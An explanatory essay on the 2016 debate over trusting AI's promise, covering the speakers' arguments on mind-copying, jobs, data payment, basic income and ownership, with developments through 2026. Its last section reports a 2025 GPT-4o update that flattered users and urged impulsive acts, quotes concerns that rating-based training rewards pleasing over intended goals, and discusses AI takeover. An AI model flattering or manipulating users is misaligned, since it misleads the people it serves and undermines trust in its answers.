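# The 2016 Intelligence Squared U.S. debate "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence"

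## What was debated, by whom, and what did each side mean by "the promise"?

On 9 March 2016, four speakers debated the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence" at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural center in New York City. Andrew Keen, a writer on the internet business, and Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, argued for the motion and won. Martine Rothblatt, who runs a biotechnology company, and James Hughes, a sociologist, argued against it. Artificial intelligence (AI) usually refers to computer systems that do tasks for which people need intelligence, such as translating a text or playing a board game, though Lanier told the audience that the term has no firm meaning.

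Intelligence Squared U.S., a nonprofit debate series that the investor Robert Rosenkranz founded in 2006, hosted the debate as part of the Y's annual festival, Seven Days of Genius. John Donvan, an ABC News correspondent who had chaired the series since 2008, moderated. The series renamed itself in April 2023, citing political polarization (Open to Debate, 2023).

The debate had three rounds. In the first, each speaker gave an opening statement from the lectern. In the second, the four speakers responded to one another and took questions from Donvan and audience members, who had 30 seconds to ask a question. In the third, they gave two-minute closing statements. The audience used keypads to vote for the motion, against it or undecided, before the first round and again after the last. The side whose share rises by more percentage points wins, whatever its total, so a team that climbs from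 20 to 35 percent beats one that climbs from 60 to 65. Keen and Lanier went from 30 to 59 percent. The rule had produced one tie in more than 100 debates, and Keen had been on stage for it.

### The motion, and the Go match

Five weeks earlier, the publicists had announced the debate with two different motions. Shore Fire Media's *Intelligence Squared U.S. Hosts Artificial Intelligence Debate with Lanier, Rothblatt, and more* (2016), dated 1 February, gives the motion as "Artificial Intelligence: The Risks Could Outweigh the Rewards" in its opening paragraph and has the final wording further down, in the line headed "WHAT."

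These are different questions. The earlier motion requires weighing harms against benefits, and because of the word "could", the proposers need only show that a bad outcome is possible. The publicists had introduced it with warnings from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. The final motion is about whether to rely on people's predictions about AI, and doesn't mention risk. That suited Lanier, who did not want to argue that machines would destroy anyone. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) had called such fear a silly way of expressing anxiety about technology. Some of the earlier framing survived in the press, as in Engadget's headline, *Watch leading thinkers debate the risks and rewards of AI*.

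The new wording also had a negative in it, and Donvan warned the audience to be careful with the keypads. The speakers had trouble with it too. Lanier, speaking for the motion, said there was only one form of it he could "argue against." Rothblatt, speaking against it, began by saying she was in favor of the motion that we should trust the promise.

The debate gained some urgency from a game of Go played in Seoul that ended in the early hours of 9 March, New York time. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the champion Lee Sedol in the first of five games of Go, a board game that computers had long struggled to master. PBS's *Google artificial intelligence beats world champion in first game of Go tournament* (2016) reported that Lee resigned after three and a half hours. The second game began at eleven that night in New York, about two hours after the debate was due to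 end, and AlphaGo went on to win the match 4–1.

In his opening remarks, Rosenkranz said that the program had learned by observing hundreds of thousands of professional games. Lanier argued that the victory therefore belonged partly to the people whose games had informed the algorithm. *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?*, Scientific American's report the next day, took up his point and described Lee as facing the aggregate of 30 million human moves.

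Lanier's description leaves out half of AlphaGo's training. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, explains in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that AlphaGo began with human games and then played itself repeatedly, reinforcing the strategies that won. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, used no human games, and became arguably the strongest player in history. Lanier's description was therefore fair but incomplete for AlphaGo, the program in the news that day, and wrong for AlphaGo Zero. Go is a special case, though, because its rules determine who has won, so a program can generate its own examples and score them. Translation, Lanier's other example, has no such rules for scoring the results.

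### The speakers

Andrew Keen ran FutureCast, a Silicon Valley discussion salon, and had published *The Internet Is Not the Answer* the year before. According to the biography that Shore Fire Media sent out, he already believed that machine intelligence may be the greatest challenge in human history.

Jaron Lanier worked at Microsoft Research. He had helped create virtual reality, and he and some friends had sold a machine-vision company to Google. According to Boran (2026), his book *Who Owns the Future?* argued that the internet's economics would make a handful of technology companies extraordinarily rich. The commentator in Open to Debate's *Don’t Trust People Who Worship Technology* thought his background made him hard to dismiss as a Luddite.

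Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer by training, founded Sirius Satellite Radio and then United Therapeutics, which she started to save her daughter from a rare lung disease. Her book *Virtually Human* (2014) is about "mind clones," digital copies of a person's mind that could outlive the body. She had also commissioned BINA48, a robot modeled on her wife, and founded a religion, the Terasem Movement. According to Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence*, one of the religion's principles is that death is optional.

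James Hughes was a sociologist and bioethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston and directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He had argued in *Citizen Cyborg* and elsewhere for a democratic form of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend their lives and their mental and physical powers.

### Lanier: the engineering and the story

Lanier spoke first and distinguished the engineering and science of AI from the storytelling about it, "the fantasy life of it," perhaps the religion of it. He distrusted the storytelling. He did the engineering for a living and said that no serious person could oppose it, pointing out that we would not even know about climate change without networks of sensors and the software to read them.

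Part of Lanier's reason for not trusting the story about AI, even if the engineering is good, was that research makes no promise to trust. Physicists had just observed gravitational waves for the first time. Lanier said this might someday lead to anti-gravity devices, but nobody has a clue, and nobody has a scientific description of a thought either. Baer (2016), who was in the audience, adopted the distinction as a working rule in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t Just Technology — It’s Also a Religion*, which treats a program that beats a human at Go as research and a prediction that you will upload your mind as closer to faith.

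The other part was about measurement. Lanier said that as an engineer he cannot define "intelligent" or "conscious," so he has no baseline for checking a claim that a machine is either. He had reviewed a student project, a machine that used elaborate software to choose a drink for each customer. People found it hard to use. The student had described it as an intelligent system, and Lanier complained that this description drew attention away from the one thing anyone could measure, how well the machine served drinks.

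Lanier's objection is a good argument against a label but a weaker one against a forecast. Someone who predicts that a program will translate a novel or prove a theorem has supplied a baseline and doesn't need to define intelligence. The objection is strongest against predictions about minds and consciousness, which were the ones Rothblatt made.

He also thought the story hurt the field. Researchers announce that they are about to replicate a person, receive funding, and lose it when they fail, which people in the field call an "AI winter." Lanier said he had watched graduate students lose their careers to it, and he defined AI as "more than anything else a funding category for research." Keen, his own debate partner, then asked whether the winters were getting shorter and the summers longer, and whether AI might at some point become real. Lanier replied that the question had no meaning without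 a definition. The exchange was awkward for their team, and I think Keen's question has aged better than Lanier's reply, because chatbots can now hold a full conversation, which Lanier had given in 2014 as an example of a typical overpromise.

In practice, Lanier wanted a "separation of church and state." He would defend people's right to believe that they will live forever in a computer. He asked only that engineers and powerful companies not build such beliefs into the technology everyone else has to use. An audience member writing for IEET, the institute that Hughes directs, took him to mean that people who deify AI should not be engineering it, which goes further than anything Lanier said on stage.

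### Keen: an ideology of liberation

Keen drew the same distinction, saying that the debate was about the promise of AI, not AI itself. He objected that philosophers had taken up the technology and were presenting it as "liberation theology." They promised that it would free us from our bodies, since our minds would live on in the cloud, and from work, since machines would do it. Keen argued that similar promises had failed before. He said that Marx had wrongly expected the Industrial Revolution to free people from work and inequality, and that the internet had produced a new elite instead of the democracy and opportunity its promoters predicted.

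The comparison with Marx is weaker than it sounded. Marx expected machinery to free workers only after they had taken it from its owners. Keen's main worry was that a few companies would own the AI, which puts him much closer to Marx than he acknowledged.

He also used "promise" in two senses. Sometimes he meant a forecast that will not come true, as when he called the end of work "nonsense" and the copying of minds a fantasy. At other times he meant a forecast that might well come true and that we are not ready for. "The promise is scary," he said, because technology is moving faster than politics or culture can. Both are reasons to withhold trust, but a listener could accept one and reject the other. By the end of his opening statement he was telling the audience that we can't at the moment trust AI itself, which he had earlier said was not up for debate.

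### Rothblatt: replication, application, fascination

Rothblatt told the audience to define its terms, and gave the promise of AI three parts.

She used *replication* to mean that we will be able to copy the human mind. She granted Lanier's point that we know little about the brain's connections, but argued that this doesn't matter because the aim is to copy what a mind does, not how a brain is built, just as people have replicated flight without replicating a bird. She had described the method in an earlier interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's online journal. It would combine the digital record a person leaves behind, such as emails, posts and purchases, with many AI programs that each reproduce some function of a mind.

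*Application* meant that the technology would be useful, so demand would lead people to develop it. Her main example was a "mental wheelchair" for people with Alzheimer's disease, an AI that could recognize their relatives and answer them roughly as the patients themselves would have. United Therapeutics already held a patent on such a system. *Fascination* meant that people would love these AIs as they love pets and friends, and would keep the friendly ones.

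The argument here rests mostly on the flight analogy, and Lanier's complaint about baselines has real force against it. Anyone can see whether an airplane is in the air, but there is no comparable way to tell whether a program that talks like your mother experiences anything when it talks. If the mental wheelchair worked perfectly and comforted every visitor, Rothblatt's promise of application would have come true, but her promise of replication would be as uncertain as before.

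Keen made a different argument. He said in closing that we value other people for their complexity, and that confidence in our ability to copy it is a dangerous fantasy. Rothblatt closed by saying that AI is better understood as an art project than a science project. She compared it to a portrait of the human mind in code instead of paint, though a portrait is a copy with no inner life.

### Hughes: condensed human intelligence

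Hughes began by saying that he and Rothblatt did not want to defend "the most extreme hyperbole," although she had predicted the replication of the human mind a few minutes earlier. He defined AI much more broadly, as a condensation of human intelligence, the writing-down of how we do things together. In that sense, he argued, AI has been around for a long time, in laws, banking systems and standard operating procedures. He took its promise to be the promise of the Enlightenment, that people who understand the world can take control of their circumstances and improve them.

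To show what rejecting that would involve, Hughes cited John Zerzan, an anarchist philosopher who holds that humanity went wrong when it invented symbolic thought. Hughes said Zerzan saw even language as a way of storing our minds outside our heads. He then asked the audience whether they would rather be alive now, which would mean siding with modernity against Zerzan, or be one of their peasant or hunter-gatherer ancestors, with a gut full of worms and a fair chance of a violent death.

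Hughes did not claim that the tools are good in themselves. He said armies use them to decide whom to kill and governments use them to suppress dissent. Future AI may produce abundance, he said, but it will not tax the rich or guarantee anyone health care. "That is on us," he repeated. So for Hughes, trusting the promise means trusting people to make those political changes.

In closing, Hughes told the story of the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who wrote a history of human progress while hiding from the Terror. Condorcet foretold the liberation of women and the end of slavery, toil, disease and death. Hughes said that the Jacobins executed him (he in fact died in a prison cell) and that we have since achieved the future he predicted. This is only partly true, because slavery is illegal and women vote, but toil, disease and death remain. Keen accused the other team of promising,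 once again, to end those three.

The larger problem with Hughes's definition is that it leaves almost no room to disagree with him. If AI is human intelligence in condensed form, then a vote for the motion is, as he told the audience, a vote "against the promise of human intelligence itself." But a person can think highly of human intelligence and still doubt a given prediction about software.

### Were they answering the same question?

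The two sides mostly argued about different questions. Lanier and Keen asked whether to believe the people who make grand forecasts, while Hughes asked whether technological progress is worth backing. A person could consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second, and I suspect many people in the hall would have.

In the second round, Keen said that Google's search algorithm is an aggregate of what its users know and that there is no artificial intelligence behind it. "It's us," he said. Hughes replied that Keen had just reiterated Hughes's own point, and he was right, because both men held that AI is human intelligence gathered up and stored. They argued opposite sides of the motion because Keen concluded that the owners of that stored intelligence owe the rest of us money, while Hughes concluded that to distrust AI is to distrust ourselves.

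Nobody on stage opposed the technology. The sides didn't divide cleanly over transhumanism either, since Lanier said he was a transhumanist "in a sense," and Keen joked that he would never have joined the team had he known. They did disagree about Rothblatt's idea of replication. She thought it would happen, Lanier thought nobody could know, and Keen thought it was a fantasy. Hughes, her partner, differed from her somewhat. He called her idea of AI "fairly embodied" and his own more diffuse, and he saw no great market for self-aware machines except among people hoping to continue their own consciousness.

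### How far off?

At the start of the debate, Rothblatt was asked whether BINA48 would ever be fully conscious. She said yes and cited satellite navigation, which had gone from nothing to three billion phones in 30 years. She expected conscious software to take about as long, which would mean the mid-2040s. She had previously predicted earlier dates. According to the personnel magazine Workforce, she had argued in *Virtually Human* that it would be a reality by 2030, and she had told Knowledge at Wharton that people would probably be including mind clones in their end-of-life instructions before the end of the 2020s. In her closing statement she spoke of decades and said that many people believe AI is "a century or more away." Kirkus Reviews' 2014 review of *Virtually Human* likewise reported that many scientists thought human-level AI might be centuries off.

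Lanier refused to give a date because he considered the timeline a "fundamental unknown" and thought that pretending otherwise was lying to ourselves. Keen said we were not ready to replicate ourselves, whether in 50 years or 100, and called it absurd, though not impossible, to expect conscious robots within five or ten years. Hughes believed that machines would eventually do everything people do, better and more safely, but did not say when.

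Little of the debate concerned what machines would be able to do, which is striking given the decade that followed. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved the 50-year-old problem of predicting a protein's shape, and by March 2026, according to Hassabis, more than three million researchers were using its database. In 2025 a version of Google's Gemini model performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest school competition in the subject. By the following spring, Gemini models were being used on open-ended problems in science and engineering, and a related program had found a new way to multiply matrices, an operation central to nearly all modern neural networks.

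These results pass Lanier's test, because judges can mark a proof and chemists can check a protein without defining intelligence. They also fit his view that no one knows what research will turn up. But they are hard to reconcile with his closing claim that digital technology is "still pretty crappy" on the inside and not that impressive. They don't vindicate Rothblatt either, since a gold medal in mathematics is not evidence that a machine is conscious. Her 2030 date is still a little over three years away.

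## Would AI take people's work, and who would gain?

Rosenkranz raised the subject of jobs in his opening remarks, before any of the debaters spoke. He said he had spent four or five years funding computer scientists who were trying to outperform the stock market. Their program beat the average by half to three-quarters of a percentage point, enough to rank among the top 10 or 15 percent of professional managers but too little to build a business on. He was struck that six people had done this while competing against teams with hundreds of analysts and traders. He thought "a handful of guys running a computer" could replace people in those jobs, who are highly educated.

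The speakers disagreed, even within the two teams, about how much of people's work AI would take. Rothblatt didn't expect technological unemployment, the loss of work because machines do it better or more cheaply. Hughes and Keen both expected it, but Hughes was glad and Keen was afraid. Lanier thought it would happen only if people talked themselves into it.

### Lanier's translators

Lanier's main example was machine translation, which his own lab worked on. A translation program learns from examples, called training data, which in this case are texts that people have already translated. Lanier said that companies get these texts by scraping the work of millions of translators "who don't even know what's happening to them," and that they need new translations every day to keep up with current events. He concluded that the translators are still doing the work and that the companies should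 pay them.

When Donvan objected that Hughes thought these people would not be needed, Lanier said that Hughes was "wrong, technically." He called the mistake "premature mystery reduction," pretending that we have something working when we don't. Lanier's mentor, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, once helped assign some graduate students to build a translator as a summer project. Lanier said it took decades, until researchers could collect enough samples from real people, and that they still didn't understand how language works.

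Lanier had made the point more harshly in 2014, when he compared the translators to laborers who believe they are building pyramids for a god but are really working for an elite. In his analogy, the god is AI and the elite are the people who run the computers.

Keen agreed that companies were taking people's work, but he thought the jobs would disappear anyway. He worried most about the expert professions, which he called the backbone of the economy, though he conceded that getting rid of lawyers might be a benefit. He asked how people would feed and clothe themselves if a few monopolies owned the machines that do everything.

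### Printing presses and tractors

Rothblatt said Keen reminded her of someone in the fifteenth century warning that the printing press would leave scribes without work. Keen replied that the press had also led to the Reformation and the Hundred Years War. He presumably meant the Thirty Years War, because the Hundred Years War ended in 1453, before Gutenberg finished his Bible.

Her other example was the tractor. She said that over 95 percent of people were on farms before the turn of the twentieth century and that less than 10 percent of the world's population raises food now. The first figure is far too high for the United States, where about 40 percent of workers farmed in 1900. The second is too low, since agriculture still employed more than a quarter of the world's workers in 2016. But she was right that the share of people who farm has fallen. Fewer than 2 percent of American workers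 farm today, and the others found different work.

Keen answered that the vast majority of economists were deeply worried, and challenged her to name some who weren't. He was exaggerating. When the Pew Research Center canvassed 1,896 technology experts in 2014, 48 percent expected machines to displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Leading economists polled by the University of Chicago's IGM Forum in 2017 were divided over whether AI and robots would substantially raise long-term unemployment.

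Rothblatt didn't name any economists. She quoted Arthur C. Clarke's rule that experts who call something impossible are almost certainly wrong. The other half of the rule is that experts who call something possible are almost certainly right, which supports the economists who worry that mass unemployment is possible.

Rothblatt's argument from history is still common. *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a version of it by David George, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. But a tractor can only do farm work, so a farmhand who lost his job to one could move to a factory or an office. If AI can learn the new jobs as quickly as people can, the history of farming is a poor guide. Rothblatt's example of a new job was programming, "the new carpentry," which is now one of the things AI does best.

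### Jobs or occupations?

Keen noticed that his opponents' answers didn't match. One was celebrating the elimination of work and the other was promising everybody new jobs, he said, so they had better make up their minds. Hughes replied that it partly depends on what a job is. He wanted to eliminate "wage slavery" and expected occupations to outlast it, as aristocrats who never had to work had still found things to do. Donvan pointed out that the aristocrats had serfs. "And we will have artificial intelligence taking care of us," Hughes said. (Scientific American credited the phrase "wage slave jobs" to Keen, but it was Hughes's.)

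This brings Hughes and Rothblatt closer than Keen acknowledged, because Rothblatt also talked about passions and "cool things to do." But having something to do doesn't cover living costs, so Hughes's answer works only with a basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whether or not they work. He supported one, and so did Rothblatt, who called it a "basic social dividend" and said we could afford it. It is less clear why we would need it if she was right that everyone will have a job.

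Keen's own team had a similar problem, which nobody raised. Keen said that AI would destroy jobs, while his teammate Lanier said that the people doing those jobs were still needed.

### Does AI still need people?

Lanier's other example, Go, held for about a year and a half, until AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol.

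Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn partly from people's work and partly from their own attempts at problems. A company first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of which people wrote. It then pays people to write good answers or grade the model's answers. Finally, the model attempts problems that a program can check, such as math problems with known solutions or code that has to pass a test, and the company adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely.

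The final stage resembles AlphaGo Zero's training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained in this way without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The training raised the model's score on a hard American mathematics exam from about 16 percent to 71 percent. Despite the "Zero" in its name, R1-Zero started from a model already trained on trillions of words.

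Companies also keep buying new human work to train AI. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals for this, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. Robotics companies are even shorter of data, since the internet holds little about how it feels to fold a shirt or fit a part. *Robotics Is Coming for Workers’ Data. It’s Time for a National Response* (McCullough, Newman and Nguyen, 2026) describes companies seeking this data in workplaces. In May 2026, workers at a factory in Tamil Nadu wore cameras on their heads to record their movements.

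Lanier was largely right that AI depends on the unseen work of people, but it doesn't follow that those people will keep their jobs. If a translator's work from 2015 is in the training data, the company can go on using it in 2026 without hiring her. If the company owes her anything, it owes her something like a royalty on old work, which is different from a job. Lanier's claim that translation systems need fresh translations every day was meant to show that translators would still be needed, but it is weaker now because language models learn to translate largely from ordinary text in many languages.

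### Data dignity, and what the courts have done

Lanier calls his proposal "data dignity" and explained it at length in *There Is No A.I.* (The New Yorker, 2023). Suppose you ask a model for an animated film of your children in an oil-painting world of talking cats. The system would calculate which painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers had most influenced the result, and they would get credit and perhaps money. The system might leave out the billions of people who only helped the model learn grammar. Over time, unions, guilds and similar bodies would bargain for larger groups of contributors.

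He also thinks companies would benefit. Models are poor at making virtual worlds because few exist to learn from, so he suggests paying people to build more. Someone who loses a tree-trimming job to a robot might earn money by inventing new topiary designs for the robots to copy.

The hard part is calculating how much each person contributed, because a model does not store its sources separately, and removing any one painter from the training data would usually change the result very little. Lanier admits these technical problems and doubts that data dignity could ever support all of society. He claimed much more in the debate, where he said that recognizing people's contributions would mean we "don't need to face technological unemployment."

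Some people have since received money for their data, mostly for other reasons. In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The settlement, which received final approval in July 2026, resolved claims about pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on books was itself fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The amount paid for a book did not depend on how much it had shaped the models' answers.

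US law is still unsettled on whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work without permission. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that two California judges found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, though one said such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. The large suits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

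Contracts have gone further than court judgments toward paying for the work AI uses. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. But the money goes to the publisher, which decides whether its writers get any of it. The translators Lanier discussed are in an even worse position, because they often don't own the copyright in their translations.

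Lanier was still making this case in April 2026, when he told an audience at Brown University that AI is "a collaboration of humans" and compared crediting its sources to citation in science, according to the university's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026). Lanier is amused, Boran reports, that chatbots now write fluent defenses of data dignity because they were trained on so much writing about it.

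### Basic income

On stage, Lanier objected to basic income partly because it would treat people as useless when they weren't, and because an agency handing out everyone's income would be "a magnet for corruption." In the New Yorker essay, he added that bad actors would try to seize control of it, as in "every communist experiment." Vi Hart, a Microsoft researcher, came to share some of his doubts. In *Changing my Mind about AI, Universal Basic Income*, Hart came to put more weight on the value of the human data behind AI and feared that a basic income could do more harm than good within the existing system.

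Lanier's worry about corruption applies at least as much to his own plan as to basic income. His plan needs a body to make a great many decisions, such as how much each painter contributed to a cartoon about cats, and every decision would be worth money to somebody. Sending everyone the same check leaves officials with few decisions to make. His premise also supports basic income. If nearly everyone helped to train these systems, and nobody can work out who contributed what, an equal payment to all is a reasonable way to compensate them.

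Keen objected that it was "utterly absurd" to think any government would have the resources or the will to support people who don't work. Hughes had already mentioned Social Security, Medicare and the British National Health Service, which societies built after the damage of industrialization. After the debate, the US government sent most adults three rounds of payments during the pandemic, and WBUR (2024) featured a program in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that pays residents $500 a month for 18 months. These payments show that governments can send people money, but none was permanent or large enough to live on.

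Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional*, reported that a British minister had called for a basic income to cushion job losses from AI. In April 2026 Elon Musk called for the federal government to provide a "universal HIGH INCOME", and claimed that it would not cause inflation because AI and robots would produce so many goods. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) accepted that AI will lower prices but denied that this makes the policy wise.

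Economists seem to prefer narrower measures. Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper to that effect and mentions retraining as an example. MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor discussed two others, wage insurance and property rights in data, in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when a worker has to take a lower-paying job. Property rights in data are close to what Lanier wants.

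### What has happened to jobs

There has been no mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.3 percent in April 2026, according to the Hoover Institution, down from the month of the debate. So far Rothblatt's prediction has held up better than Keen's, at least for overall unemployment.

Translators have done worse than the total suggests. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more with parts where they used it less. For each extra percentage point of use, the number of translators grew about 0.7 points more slowly. They estimated that the country would otherwise have added 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023, a period mostly before chatbots. One translator, Joe Williams, said in Into AI Safety's *Reclaiming UBI in the AI Age w/ Joe Williams* that AI had seriously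 reduced his work and he was moving into research on economics and AI.

Employment has also weakened for young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of millions of American payroll records, found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in these jobs had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Employment among software developers of that age had fallen nearly 20 percent from its peak, while employment among older developers had held steady or grown. AI may not be the whole cause, since interest rates rose and technology companies cut back in the same years, but the gap remained when the study compared workers within the same firm.

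Programmers as a group have plenty of job openings. The Hoover article cites a count of more than 67,000 software engineering vacancies in April 2026, the most in over three years. One reason may be that people still have to decide what to build and release it. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

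Hughes guessed that creative jobs were the safest, and gave the example of his daughter, an opera singer. If machines could replace opera, he said, the record player would have done it. That is a good argument about live performance, where the audience pays to see a person, but it doesn't apply to illustrators or copywriters, whose customers only want the picture or the text.

His larger hope was that society would respond to job losses as it had to the Industrial Revolution. Balcazar doubts this in *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too*. Because AI helps some workers and harms others, he thinks they are unlikely to unite, and that rising inequality will make it easier for the rich to block redistribution. He also argues that AI can't replace most labor because no program can solve certain problems in mathematical logic, but this argument is weaker, since workers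 such as accountants can't solve those problems either. Hughes has discussed unions with Orban, along with the new forms of worker organization that automation may require.

### Who owns it

Keen said Google would probably be the first company worth a trillion dollars. Apple reached that value first, in August 2018, and Google's parent company followed in January 2020. Rothblatt replied that Google would be passé in 20 years, as IBM had become. Ten years later, Google is still one of the three leading developers of AI.

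The other two are OpenAI, which was three months old on the night of the debate, and Anthropic, which did not yet exist. So new companies can still break in, as Rothblatt expected, but they need a great deal of money. In *Do We Really Want a No-Hands Job From Silicon Valley?*, Keen noted that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook had committed $700 billion to AI infrastructure for 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP. He now seems more worried about the owners than about the end of work. In Keen On America's *That Sounds Incredibly Boring* (2026), a guest looked forward to a future in which nobody has to work, and Keen said it sounded "incredibly boring."

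Lanier now sounds more like his partner in the 2016 debate. In The Free Press' *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco*, he said the issue was not the language model but "the concentration of power and wealth around who owns it."

Rothblatt's answer to this in 2016 was open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. She expected millions of hackers to build AI with it. Keen said that open source had had no success and probably never would. He was wrong about the software even then, since Google's Android phones ran on Linux, the best-known open-source system. But Android also shows why he was worried, because Google controlled the phones even though thousands of volunteers had improved Linux without pay.

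AI has followed a similar pattern. Several companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough hardware can run the models. The best of these models are Chinese and trail the leading closed ones by some months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, led them in December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* By the summer of 2026, even Keen was asking in *Kill Bill or Kill Keith?* whether Chinese open-source AI might be the answer to American companies that wanted to make their dominance permanent.

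A few months' lag is short enough to limit what the leaders can charge. But companies, not Rothblatt's hackers, build these models, and a company can stop releasing the weights whenever it likes. In November 2026 Alibaba, which had released the weights of many earlier models, withheld those of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max.

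## Could AI become dangerous, or a mind with rights?

Hughes thought politics would determine whether AI did good or harm. Rothblatt argued that AI would turn out friendly because people would choose the friendly kind.

Rothblatt's argument starts with replication, the copying of minds, which she had compared to building aircraft. She argued that people will want such copies because there is probably nothing we value more than other people. "We like to go fast, we make artificial horses," she told the audience, and because we love minds, we will make artificial minds. For instance, she thought families would want the mental wheelchair for relatives with dementia. Once such minds exist, she expected buyers and programmers to keep the friendly ones and reject the rest, just as they would reject a stove that explodes or a car that doesn't stop when you brake.

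The last step doesn't depend on the others. It applies to any AI that people can choose or reject, including today's chatbots, so we can test it without knowing whether anyone will ever copy a mind.

### Friendly or merely pleasing

Cars with bad brakes suit Rothblatt's argument unusually well because the driver finds out quickly and is among those hurt, and the manufacturer can recall the other cars before they crash. For her argument to work with AI, users must be able to tell a friendly system from one that merely pleases them. They must also suffer the harm of a bad choice themselves, and that harm must appear while someone can still correct it. Even cars don't always meet these conditions. American buyers put up with cars without seat belts until the federal government required belts in 1968.

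An audience member writing for IEET compared the selection of AI to breeding crops and domestic animals. Dog breeding makes that comparison less reassuring. Although people adore pugs, breeders have given them faces so flat that many struggle to breathe.

OpenAI ran into the problem of pleasing users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the small number of users who tried the update before the launch seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the users' response. It began withdrawing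 the update three days after the full release and admitted that launching it had been "the wrong call."

This case partly supports Rothblatt, because people noticed the problem and the company fixed it within days. But the users who tried the model first had preferred the flattering version. The flattery was also so heavy that people were soon posting examples as jokes. Milder flattery would have been harder to spot, and users might have kept rating it highly.

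Companies now apply a version of Rothblatt's selection during training by having people grade a model's answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in November 2026 that getting answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended." Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton and his fellow speaker Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method, called it a temporary band-aid.

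Lanier raised a related objection on stage when Donvan asked him whether we would love our AIs. He said that people are sociable and will give even Siri a chance, but that "you kind of lower yourself to make the computer seem smarter." His example was teaching to the test, where teachers change their lessons to score well under an algorithm that doesn't quite capture good teaching. If he's right, the people selecting the product change along with it, and their approval becomes a worse guide over time.

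Rothblatt was right that people would grow fond of AIs. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. When the company replaced GPT-4o with a newer model that August, so many users protested that it quickly brought the old one back for subscribers. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the link doesn't prove that chatbot use caused the loneliness or dependence. Still, affection makes Rothblatt's selection less reliable, because people are slow to give up something they love, even when it is bad for them.

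Scott Timberg, who wrote about the debate for Salon, asked when technology had ever arrived only in forms that everyone likes. He mentioned computer viruses, weapons that reach terrorists, and digital surveillance. Each of these has users who are satisfied with it. A government that buys software to watch its citizens chooses the product that works best for the government, and the citizens have no say in the choice.

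Rothblatt conceded part of this in her opening statement. She said there would be bad AI and broken applications, and that some copied minds would be as troubled as people with an antisocial personality disorder. She trusted millions of hackers to make the good outweigh the bad. That may be enough if each bad system does limited damage, but not if a single one can do irreversible damage.

### Takeover on stage

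An AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and gain power over people, would be damage of that kind. Nick Hill, an audience member, raised the possibility. He said humans have adapted to earlier technologies because we were always the smartest beings on earth, and asked how we would stay on the good side of something smarter that could copy itself.

Rothblatt called this a false dichotomy. She said an AI would have to be as human as we are to be intelligent, so there would be a continuum between us and it. AlphaGo's win that morning was a problem for this view, since the program had beaten a champion without being human in any other way. Even if she were right, that wouldn't be very reassuring, because humans have often seized power over other humans. Lanier compared smarter machines to markets, which already do things that planners can't, and said we should use both as tools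 and not worship them.

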